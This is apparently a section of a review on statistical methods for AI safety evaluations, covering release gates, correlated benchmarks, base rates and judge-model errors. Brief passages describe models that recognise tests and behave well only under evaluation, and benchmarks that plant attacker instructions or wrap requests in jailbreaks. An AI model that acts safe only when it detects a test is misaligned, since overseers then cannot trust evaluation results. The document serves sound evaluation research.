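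### Wrong claims about "most" evaluations

An evaluator claiming that most evaluations show faults also needs to know how often the model is flagged when only a few do. Song and Tseng simulated this for ten genetic studies of 10,000 genes, each with 50 patients and 50 controls. A thousand genes had a real effect in at least one study, and for each of these the number of studies with an effect was equally likely to be any number from one to ten. The aim was to find genes with an effect in at least six studies. The table shows averages over 100 simulations. Each rule except vote counting was set so that about 5% of the genes it detected had no effect in any study.

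| Rule | Genes detected | Share with an effect in fewer than six studies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 958 | 46% |
| Fisher | 935 | 42% |
| Stouffer | 859 | 36% |
| Sixth smallest | 620 | 18% |
| Vote counting | 234 | 0.03% |
| Maximum | 201 | 7% |

The sixth-smallest p-value matched the aim best, but almost one in five of its detections was wrong. Song and Tseng consider these mistakes minor because most of the wrongly detected genes had effects in four or five studies. The maximum rule and vote counting made fewer wrong detections but missed many genes with effects in at least six studies. The exact choice of r mattered little. Of the genes detected with r = 6, 96% were also detected with r = 5 and 83% with r = 7.

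Valid tests of the claim keep the error rate down but lose power. When the model has a fault on every evaluation and each of the five tests has 80% power, a valid claim that most are faulty requires three p-values below 0.017 and succeeds about 75% of the time. A valid claim that all five are faulty requires five p-values below 0.05 and succeeds only 33% of the time. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) reports a similar drop for four studies that all have real effects. Power was 100% for claiming at least one or at least two effects, 89% for at least three and 37% for all four.

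### Base rates and the costs of errors

A false-alarm rate and a miss rate do not determine which flag is best. That also depends on how many of the candidate models are faulty and on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to hold back a good one. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the two in a single number:

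κ = (bad models / good models) × (cost of releasing a bad one / cost of flagging a good one)

The calculation for groups of AI judges that vote to approve or reject a proposal also applies to tests that a model passes or fails. To minimise expected cost, the evaluator should release a model if its results are more than κ times as likely for a good model as for a bad one.

Suppose each of five independent tests fails 70% of bad models and 5% of good ones. A good model is then 3.17 times as likely as a bad one to pass a given test (0.95/0.30) and 0.071 times as likely to fail it (0.05/0.70). Multiplying these factors across the five tests gives the strength of evidence for each number of failures.

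| Tests failed out of five | Likelihood for a good model divided by that for a bad one | Strictest flag that still releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 318 | 1 or more failures (one-fail) |
| 1 | 7.2 | 2 or more |
| 2 | 0.16 | 3 or more (majority) |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 4 or more |
| 4 | 0.00008 | 5 (all-fail) |

If good and bad models are equally common and releasing a bad one is as serious as holding back a good one, κ is 1 and the evaluator should tolerate one failure. If releasing a bad model is 100 times as serious, κ is 100 and the one-fail flag is best. If only one model in 20 is bad and the two errors are equally serious, κ falls to 0.053, which justifies the majority flag. If one in 20 is bad and releasing it is 100 times as serious, κ is 5.3 and the evaluator should again tolerate only one failure. The all-fail flag is best only when κ is below 0.00008. With equal numbers of good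 and bad models, holding back a good one would have to be about 12,000 times as serious as releasing a bad one, which is hard to imagine for a safety decision.

If κ is above 318, even passing all five tests does not justify release, and the evaluator needs more or better tests. Kaur derives the same rule for a single benchmark on which the model gives no harmful answers. If the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the result must be at least 100 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% to this standard takes 915 harmless answers. For rates ten times lower, it takes 9,204.

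The figures in the table assume that the votes are independent. Li and Hai prove that, however the votes depend on each other, the best threshold for release never becomes more lenient as κ rises.

### Correlated tests and strict release gates

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, uses the same error rates to ask how many tests a model should have to pass before release. He assumes a much worse population of models, with 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, as might happen when a developer screens checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run. The target is a precision of 99%, meaning that a candidate that passes the required tests has a 99% chance of being acceptable.

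Precision depends on q, the share of bad candidates that the gate releases, and σ, the share of good ones:

precision = 1 / (1 + 100 × q/σ)

To reach 99%, the gate must release good candidates at 9,900 times the rate of bad ones. A good candidate is 3.17 times as likely as a bad one to pass one independent test, about 3,200 times as likely to pass seven, and about 10,100 times as likely to pass eight. A pass-all gate therefore needs eight tests and releases 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the good candidates. If good and bad candidates were equally common, four tests would be enough.

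Pollanen then lets the tests err together. Each candidate gets a hidden score on each test, and passes if the score is above a cutoff:

score on test j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × εⱼ

The variables θ and εⱼ are independent and standard normal. All of a candidate's tests share the same θ, but each test has its own εⱼ, so ρ is the correlation between the scores. Across the whole suite, θ measures how hard a bad candidate's flaw is to detect, or how easy a good candidate's quality is to see. The cutoffs keep each test's error rates at 30% and 5% whatever the correlation. Given θ, the tests are independent and the number of passes is binomial, so q and σ are averages of binomial probabilities over θ.

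Pollanen proves that if ρ is the same for good and bad candidates, each additional pass that a gate requires raises its precision, because more passes are always stronger evidence that the candidate is good. Adding tests to a pass-all gate also raises precision, which approaches 100% as the suite grows, but the share of good candidates kept approaches zero. A team that cared only about precision would always choose pass-all, however many good models it rejected. Pollanen instead recommends the most lenient gate that meets the target.

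A gate that requires s passes out of K tests is an r-of-K flag with r = K − s + 1. The pass-all gate is the one-fail flag, and a gate that requires 15 passes out of 20 flags a model that fails six or more tests. The table gives the results in terms of flags.

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed for 99% precision with the one-fail flag | Good models kept | Most lenient flag with 80 tests | Good models kept |
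|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% | 40 or more failures | nearly all |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% | 17 or more | 99% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% | 1 or more | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% | none reaches 99% | |

The flag can still meet the target if it allows the release of models that fail almost half of 80 independent tests, or a majority of 200. This isn't possible when the tests are correlated, because if several tests miss a flaw, the rest tend to miss it too. A bad model would pass all of 20 tests once in 29 billion times if the tests were independent, but about once in 1,060 times if their correlation were 0.3.

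One of Pollanen's examples applies this to a release decision. A training run has produced 500 checkpoints, and past experience suggests that ten meet the standard. The team has 12 benchmarks and assumes a correlation of 0.2. No gate reaches 99% precision. The one-fail flag comes closest at 94%, releasing 0.4 bad checkpoints on average and keeping 62% of the good ones. Tolerating one failure keeps 86% of the good ones but releases 2.3 bad checkpoints, which lowers precision to 79%. Even if the tests were independent, a majority flag would release about 58 bad checkpoints along with the ten good ones.

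The result in this example is also sensitive to the correlation, which the team has not measured. If the real correlation is 0.4, the team releases 4.3 bad checkpoints instead of 0.4 under the one-fail flag, and the flag's precision is 62%. This is a bigger change than tolerating a failure makes. The number of tests needed for 99% precision rises from 22 to 216.

The team could avoid assuming a correlation by measuring the gate's error rates directly on models already known to be good or bad. Pollanen calculates how many models the team would need to choose among 20 gates with 95% confidence. If the gate keeps at least 30% of good candidates, the team must test about 221,000 bad ones, and the gate must release none of them. If it keeps only 9.7%, the number rises to about 682,000. These are whole models, not prompts, and checkpoints from one training run do not automatically count as independent.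 No developer could plausibly assemble that many. The numbers are so large mainly because of the base rate. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the 221,000 would fall to about 2,200.

Pollanen's analysis makes the common-test assumption, so the lenient flags in the table would be dangerous for a battery that covers weapons and child safety. Pollanen warns that mandatory requirements belong in separate pass-all checks. The analysis also gives every test the same error rates and every pair of tests the same correlation. Its precision applies to a random candidate that clears the gate, not to a winner the team picks afterwards.

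The theorem on stricter gates can fail if bad models' results are more strongly correlated than good models'. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges who each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. If their errors on bad proposals are strongly enough correlated, unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight of the nine, because it may mean that all the judges have made the same mistake about a bad proposal. A safety battery could have this problem if some bad models recognise tests and behave well in all of them. A perfect record would then be partly a sign of that behaviour, and a stricter gate would not help.

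### Looking for harm and looking for safety

Pollanen's gates count passes whether or not a pass is evidence of safety. Zhang and colleagues simulated two kinds of pass-all gate. One releases a model unless a test detects harm, and the other requires evidence of safety on every test. The researchers consider an update to a model already in use and divide the evaluation data into slices, such as languages or groups of customers. The update is harmful if its average score falls by more than 0.02 on any slice.

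The harmful update in the simulation lost 0.022 on one slice and gained 0.08 on each of the others. The safe update gained 0.01 on every slice. Each slice had 512 examples. The gate that tests for harm divided its 5% significance level by the number of slices (Bonferroni's rule), while the gate that tests for safety used an exact intersection-union test at the full 5%. The table gives release rates over 20,000 trials.

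| Slices | Harmful update released if no test detects harm | Harmful update released only on evidence of safety | Safe update released only on evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 24% |

The 99.7% is a worst case for the gate that tests for harm. The update exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, about a quarter of the standard error, so even a single test would rarely have detected it. A more harmful update would be easier to detect, and releasing this one might do little damage. As in the earlier example with five evaluations, the correction for multiple tests makes the gate even less likely to detect harm.

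The intersection-union test keeps its error rate below 5% with any number of slices, but it rejects most safe updates when there are 32 slices. With 128 examples per slice, the safe update passed in 48% of trials with one slice and in none with 32. Increasing the data to 2,048 examples per slice made it pass in every trial.

Correlation between the slices made the evidence-based gate more useful. With 32 slices, Zhang and colleagues found that the safe update's chance of release was 24% when the slices shared none of the chance variation in their examples, 63% when they shared half and 96% when they shared all of it. The harmful update's chance stayed just under 3%. In Pollanen's calculations, correlation made bad models harder to catch, because a bad model there is bad on every test and correlation takes away the extra chances to catch it. Zhang and colleagues' harmful update is bad on only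 one slice and must pass that slice's test whatever happens on the others. Whether correlated tests are a problem therefore depends partly on how many tests a fault affects.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 slightly harmful updates to show why the evidence-based gate needs a correction for the number of versions tested. If the developer released any update that passed, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one update on separate development data and testing only that one also kept the rate at or below 5%. The simulated updates had independent scores. Successive checkpoints of a real model would behave more alike, so the uncorrected rate would probably be lower, but the developer would have no guarantee of how much lower.

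### From simulated batteries to real ones

One realistic simulated case is enough to show that a rule can fail, but a simulation in which a rule works supports it only for the fault patterns, error rates and correlations simulated. The intersection-union test is an exception because of Berger's proof. To show that the other rules work, the evaluator needs to measure how real tests perform on cases where the right answer is known.

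Li and Hai made such measurements for AI judges, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on factual claims, worked mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions, each already known to be good or bad. They estimated each judge's error rates and the correlations between judges on half of the items, then predicted the loss at every voting threshold on the other half. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in actual losses when they included the correlations, and 84% when they assumed independence.

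Base rates and costs mattered more than correlations. On Li and Hai's scale, majority voting had an average cost of 60.3. Choosing the threshold to suit κ, while still assuming independence, lowered this to 52.5, and including the correlations lowered it only to 50.8. An evaluator who knows nothing about the correlations can therefore improve on majority voting by taking costs into account. This may not carry over fully to safety batteries, because the study used values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and at most nine judges. Pollanen's base rate of 100 bad candidates for each good one is far outside that range, and there the correlation changes the answer completely.

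Correlations between freely downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6, above the highest value in Pollanen's tables. Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical. These correlations are between judges rather than safety evaluations, so an evaluator cannot use them to choose a row of Pollanen's table. But they make independence a poor default assumption when evaluations use language models to label the answers.

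Zhang and colleagues also tried their evidence-based gate on real data, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, and the gate tolerated a loss of up to three percentage points of accuracy on each. In one set of five runs, further training on all the digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the versions proposed for release were also better on average than the original. The gate still rejected all five versions, as it had in five earlier runs with a different training method. Each slice had only about 36 test examples, which gave an error margin of 41 percentage points, so even a perfect network could not have passed. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 6,700 examples per slice. A less conservative test would need fewer, but with many slices and small samples, a gate with a proven error limit would still almost never release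 anything.

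## Do safety benchmarks measure the same thing? Evidence from scores across models

A majority flag works as a vote only if every evaluation tests the same hypothesis about the model, which is the common-test assumption. If the evaluations all measured one underlying tendency, a model with a high unsafe rate on one benchmark would usually have a high rate on the others. Several research groups have checked this by running the same models on several benchmarks. They usually compare the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

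### Rankings on agent benchmarks

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve language models on four benchmarks for agents that act through tools. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to meet a performance target at the expense of ethical or legal constraints. The table gives the unsafe rates for five of the models.

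| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of the eleven models that completed AgentHarm. Among all twelve, it had the highest rate on ODCV-Bench and the lowest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same total. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, with p = 0.94 under the null hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, and W would have to be about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

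The benchmarks show no sign of agreement with or without InjecAgent, which hardly separated the models because ten of the twelve had a rate of zero. Recalculating W from the published rates, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 in both cases.

The AgentDojo rates matter more. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. But the same three models followed none of the planted instructions in InjecAgent's 50 cases. If a scoring error reversed the AgentDojo rates, the correct W would be about 0.56, with p = 0.01, and the study would be evidence of agreement. The models' order was similar in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, but this doesn't rule out a reversal, which would preserve that similarity. The direction of that column is worth checking before relying on the result.

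*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, using AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, the model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each is unsafe. The 18 models that completed all three benchmarks again ranked differently on each. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's planted instructions, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1-nano, and recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

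But they also found that models with good AgentHarm scores tended to do well on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that Wang and colleagues wrapped in jailbreak prompts. The correlation among 19 models was 0.72 after an adjustment for general knowledge (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this agreement fits what the common-test assumption predicts for evaluations of a single harm.

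### Benchmarks with the same label

The agent benchmarks were not meant to measure one thing, so their low agreement is not very surprising. A harder test is whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They left out four that no longer separated the best models from the average ones and four with formatting problems.

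Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently. Correlations among safety benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

Desai and colleagues then used latent traits to predict models' results on individual questions. A latent trait is a hidden quantity estimated from a model's passes and failures on other questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions from one shared trait with predictions from a separate trait for each benchmark. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate traits improved accuracy by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. These gains are small but consistent with the rankings.

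Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than the property they are named for. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

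Even a single benchmark may cover several hypotheses. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better than any single trait did, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.258 instead of 0.322. About a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text, so a model could exceed a 1% tolerance on HarmBench through those items alone, even if it refused every request about weapons.

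General ability looks quite different. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimated how many independent signals a set of scores contains. They split the variation between models into independent directions, where λ is the variance along each, and calculated

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This number equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. It was 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models. Six equally variable scores would give the same value if every pair had a correlation of about 0.7. A majority vote among the six benchmarks would therefore be fairly close to a vote on one question, although BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have a correlation of 0.96, would in effect give one result two votes.

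### Scores that point in opposite directions

Some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated each model's latent ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, a single common factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". The number of factors is uncertain because some criteria favoured two, but one was clearly too few.

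Benchmarks with the same label again did not always group together. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer all test whether a model refuses harmful requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench grouped together, with a correlation of 0.89, but AdvBench grouped with a health benchmark and Do-Not-Answer with a test of truthfulness.

Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which are higher when a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on the HarmBench pair. The average correlation among the three benchmarks was −0.18. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score and changed nothing else, the average rose to 0.78. The reversal also made the combined score easier to estimate from a small sample. The ranking from 25 well-chosen questions had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79.

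Reversing the over-refusal score makes the composite coherent, but it counts needless refusals as safety. Leaving the score as it is causes a different problem when a model is flagged for failing most tests. With two refusal benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark, a model that complies with every request fails two of the three and is flagged, while a model that refuses every request fails only one and is not. With one refusal benchmark and two over-refusal benchmarks, the outcomes are reversed. Over-refusal needs its own limit because the flag otherwise depends on how many benchmarks of each type the evaluator included.

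### What small samples of models leave open

A defender of pooling can reply that most of these correlations come from few models and so may be unstable. Wang and colleagues found such instability in their data. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge were less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. When they left out one developer's models at a time from the full 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

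The table shows roughly how far the true correlation could be from an observed value of zero, based on the standard approximation for a 95% interval.

| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 7 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 12 | −0.57 to 0.57 |
| 18 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| 53 | −0.27 to 0.27 |
| 134 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The approximation treats the models as independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the real intervals are wider. For five models and four benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates that the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is extremely wide, so the composite could be anything from useless to very good.

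Adding more models to the comparison helps only if they are similar to the one being evaluated. In a selection of 188 well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, largely because the full set has a different mix of model sizes and larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. An evaluator judging a new frontier model learns little from a correlation that mostly reflects the gap between small and large models.

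Low correlations can also arise when benchmarks do measure the same thing. Chance error pulls correlations towards zero, and so does a lack of variation between models. Stewart and colleagues could not analyse three of the four refusal datasets in the HELM Safety suite because the average pass rate on each was between 92% and 94%.

Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations may reflect the nature of the concept. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not go together. The score would not be faulty if pulse and muscle tone did not correlate, and a missing pulse could not be ignored even if the other four signs were fine.

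This uncertainty doesn't justify flagging a model only when most tests fail. A rule that lets good results outweigh a bad one needs positive evidence that the evaluations test the same hypothesis, whereas a separate limit for each evaluation works whether or not they do. The larger studies, with 53 and 134 models, also give the clearest evidence against a single safety trait.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

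All these studies correlate scores across models. An evaluator deciding about one model also needs to know two other correlations, which cannot be estimated from those scores.

| Correlation between | What the evaluator compares | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Scores across models | Different models' unsafe rates on two evaluations | Whether the evaluations could be measuring one tendency |
| P-values for one model | Chance errors when both evaluations run repeatedly on the same model | Whether Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas give correct p-values |
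| Misses among unsafe models | Which unsafe models pass each evaluation | How many more unsafe models a second evaluation catches |

A measured score is the model's true unsafe rate plus a chance error, so the covariance of two scores has two parts:

covariance of scores = covariance of true rates + average covariance of chance errors

Differences in true rates usually account for most of the variation in scores across models. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, and the chance errors have one of 3 points. If two evaluations measure the same harm with separate random samples of prompts, their scores have a correlation of 400/409, or 0.98, across models. But for any one model the chance errors are independent, so Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas need no correction. If an evaluator mistook 0.98 for the correlation between chance errors and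 corrected for it, two p-values of 0.06 would combine to about 0.06 under Stouffer's rule instead of 0.014, and the evaluator would fail to flag a model that should have been flagged.

Scores can also look independent even when the tests share chance errors. If the true rates were unrelated but the chance errors were always identical, the correlation between scores would be only 9/409, or about 0.02. Stouffer's formula would then count the same chance error twice.

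How often two evaluations miss the same unsafe model has to be calculated separately from the correlation between their results across all models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and two evaluations each fail half of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones. If the misses are independent, 25 unsafe models pass both evaluations. The correlation between the two sets of pass-or-fail results across all 1,000 models is still 0.47, because the safe models pass both. If the two evaluations miss the same 50 models, the second catches no unsafe models that the first missed.

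Pollanen's correlation, which determined how many tests a release gate needs, describes the hidden scores of models that are all truly good or all truly bad. Neither Kendall's W nor a correlation between leaderboard scores can replace it. An evaluator needs a set of models already known to be unsafe in order to estimate how often evaluations miss the same faults. To estimate how much two evaluations' chance errors depend on each other, the evaluator has to repeat both on one model with fresh prompts.

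### Grouping evaluations by harm

If the evaluations concern different harms, they don't test a single shared hypothesis, so a majority rule tests only whether most of the harms exceed their limits. A developer rarely needs to know that. Suppose an evaluator tolerates an unsafe rate of 20% on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, leaving out the doubtful AgentDojo rates, and counts a benchmark as failed if the whole 95% interval is above 20%. Of the eleven models with complete results, eight are flagged if one failure is enough, only Grok 4.20 is flagged if a majority must fail, and none are flagged if all three must fail. The majority rule doesn't flag Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke constraints in 45% of its ODCV-Bench runs, because it did well on the other two benchmarks, which test something else.

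Each harm therefore needs its own limit, and pooling makes sense among evaluations of the same harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, provide evidence on which harms have evaluations that can be pooled. They compared the rankings of 13 open models on five benchmarks, one category of harm at a time. The table shows the average correlation between rankings for the same harm on different benchmarks, and between rankings for that harm and other harms on the same benchmark.

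| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

On these figures, pooling several fraud evaluations looks reasonable, but pooling privacy evaluations does not, because a model's position depends mostly on which privacy benchmark the evaluator uses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that many of the disputed cases fall between explaining a harmful practice and helping with it, as when a user asks how data breaches can reveal private information.

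The right-hand column shows that scores for different harms within one benchmark also correlate strongly, so correlation alone is not enough to group evaluations. This may be partly because three of the 13 models were versions with their refusals removed, which would rank as unsafe on almost any harm. Even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained, and averaging could hide a model that refuses to help with fraud but helps with weapons, which is exactly the kind of model an evaluator must catch. Two evaluations belong in one group if their prompts concern the same harm and models also rank similarly on them.

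In the running example, grouping the evaluations by harm can let the evaluator identify a second harm. Suppose the p-value of 0.004 comes from a weapons evaluation, those of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20 from three independent fraud evaluations, and that of 0.60 from a privacy evaluation. Stouffer's rule combines the three fraud results into a p-value of 0.007. With three harms, Bonferroni's rule sets the threshold for each at 0.05/3, or 0.017, so the evaluator can conclude that the model exceeds its limits for both weapons and fraud. No single fraud result falls below that threshold, and without grouping, the evaluator using Holm's procedure could draw this conclusion only for weapons.

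A bad grouping can also hide a fault. If the evaluator pooled the weapons and privacy evaluations, Stouffer's rule would give a p-value of 0.045. This is above the threshold of 0.025 for two groups, so the evaluator would not flag the model on that pair, despite the evidence about weapons. The evaluator should therefore fix the groups before seeing the results, and leave an evaluation on its own if it is unclear which group it belongs to.

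## Shared judges, shared prompts and models that recognise tests

The p-value of 0.007 for the three fraud evaluations relies on their chance errors being independent. Evaluations of the same harm make the most sense to pool, but they are also the most likely to share prompts, and an evaluator may well grade them all with the same judge model.

Anything that evaluations share can cause random dependence, a common bias or both. Random dependence makes the measured rates rise and fall together around the correct average. A common bias makes the average wrong, and no combination rule can correct that error.

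| What the evaluations share | Random dependence | Common bias |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | only if it grades the same or very similar answers | yes |
| Copied or clustered prompts | yes | if they all leave out the same kinds of request, or the model trained on them |
| Test harness, system prompt or checkpoint | if the choice of setup is arbitrary | if it differs from the released version |
| A model that recognises tests | if recognition varies from run to run | yes, in either direction |

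### A judge that misses a quarter of unsafe answers

Suppose one judge grades all five evaluations, labels a quarter of the unsafe answers safe and never labels a safe answer unsafe. On average, each measured unsafe rate is then three-quarters of the true rate. The table shows the effect on a model with a different unsafe rate in each evaluation. As before, each evaluation has 200 prompts and a tolerance of 1%, and the model fails an evaluation if the judge labels six or more answers unsafe.

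| True unsafe rate | Average measured rate | Chance of failing with a perfect judge | Chance of failing with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75% | 94% | 76% |
| 3% | 2.25% | 56% | 30% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 21% | 8% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Adding more evaluations with the same judge cannot correct this. Suppose the model's true rate of unsafe answers is 1.2% in every evaluation, and the judge grades 100,000 answers in total. It will label about 900 of them unsafe, fewer than the 1,000 expected at the tolerated rate. The p-value for the hypothesis that the model's rate is at or above the tolerated rate is then below 0.001, so a model outside tolerance would pass even a gate that requires evidence of safety.

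The five counts are still independent because the judge grades different answers in each evaluation, so an evaluator who checked for correlated chance errors would find none.

If the evaluator knows the miss rate, Feng and colleagues' correction lowers the tolerated rate of unsafe labels to 0.75%, so the test fails at five unsafe labels in 200 instead of six. The chance of catching a model with a true unsafe rate of 3% rises from 30% to 47%. It stays below the 56% for a perfect judge because the correction cannot recover the unsafe answers the judge missed.

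### Judge errors in real evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. When the same judge grades both models, its errors cancel out of the comparison only if it makes the same errors on both.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe a case where an automated judge's errors affected two models unequally. They reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, estimating the counts from a chart. The judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. Human graders rated 92% and 90% safe, which gives a p-value of about 0.38. The judge had understated o1's safety by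 4.5 percentage points and Claude's by 11. Beyer and colleagues still accept the published paper's wider findings, because these also draw on larger internal datasets.

They then compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. One judge was consistently stricter about what counts as a successful attack. The gap varied by up to 24 percentage points between models and up to 25 between attacks, which matters more than a constant gap would. Without human labels, the comparison shows that at least one judge was often wrong, but not which one.

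Repeated attacks make a judge's false labels more damaging. Some automated attacks make up to 60 attempts at each prompt and count a success if the judge labels any answer unsafe. If the judge mislabels 2% of safe answers, independently each time, a model that never gives an unsafe answer will seem to fail on 70% of prompts.

A judge can also be reliable for one harm and unreliable for another. In *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three judge models labelled 200 answers in each of several scenarios. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.89 for requests that mix languages, 0.83 for jailbreaks and 0.44 for conversations in which a user presses the model to agree. The last figure may be low partly because very few of those answers were unsafe, which makes kappa unstable. In a battery that covers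 all three, one judge could still distort some results far more than others.

### Human-labelled samples

When researchers have people label a sample of the answers, they often use those labels only to report how well the judge agrees with humans, then run their tests on the judge's labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a judge that follows human scores closely adds little noise, so even a small systematic error becomes statistically significant.

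Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the estimate. With unsafe answers counted as 1 and safe ones as 0, the basic formula is

corrected rate = judge's unsafe rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked answers

The corrected rate is right on average even if the judge is biased, as long as the checked answers are a random sample and the human labels are right. Its standard error includes the uncertainty of the correction, so a small labelled sample gives a wide interval. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2.

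Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. This works well in their field, where attacks often succeed on more than half of the prompts, but rare harms require many more labels. If only 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains about one unsafe answer. Even if human graders find no missed unsafe answers in that sample, the judge could still be missing unsafe answers that make up 3% of all answers, three times the tolerance. In the worked example with a true unsafe rate of 3%, the unsafe answers the judge misses make up 0.75% of all answers. The correction from 100 random checks has a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, larger than the error it is meant to remove. With 2,000 checks, the standard error falls to 0.19 points.

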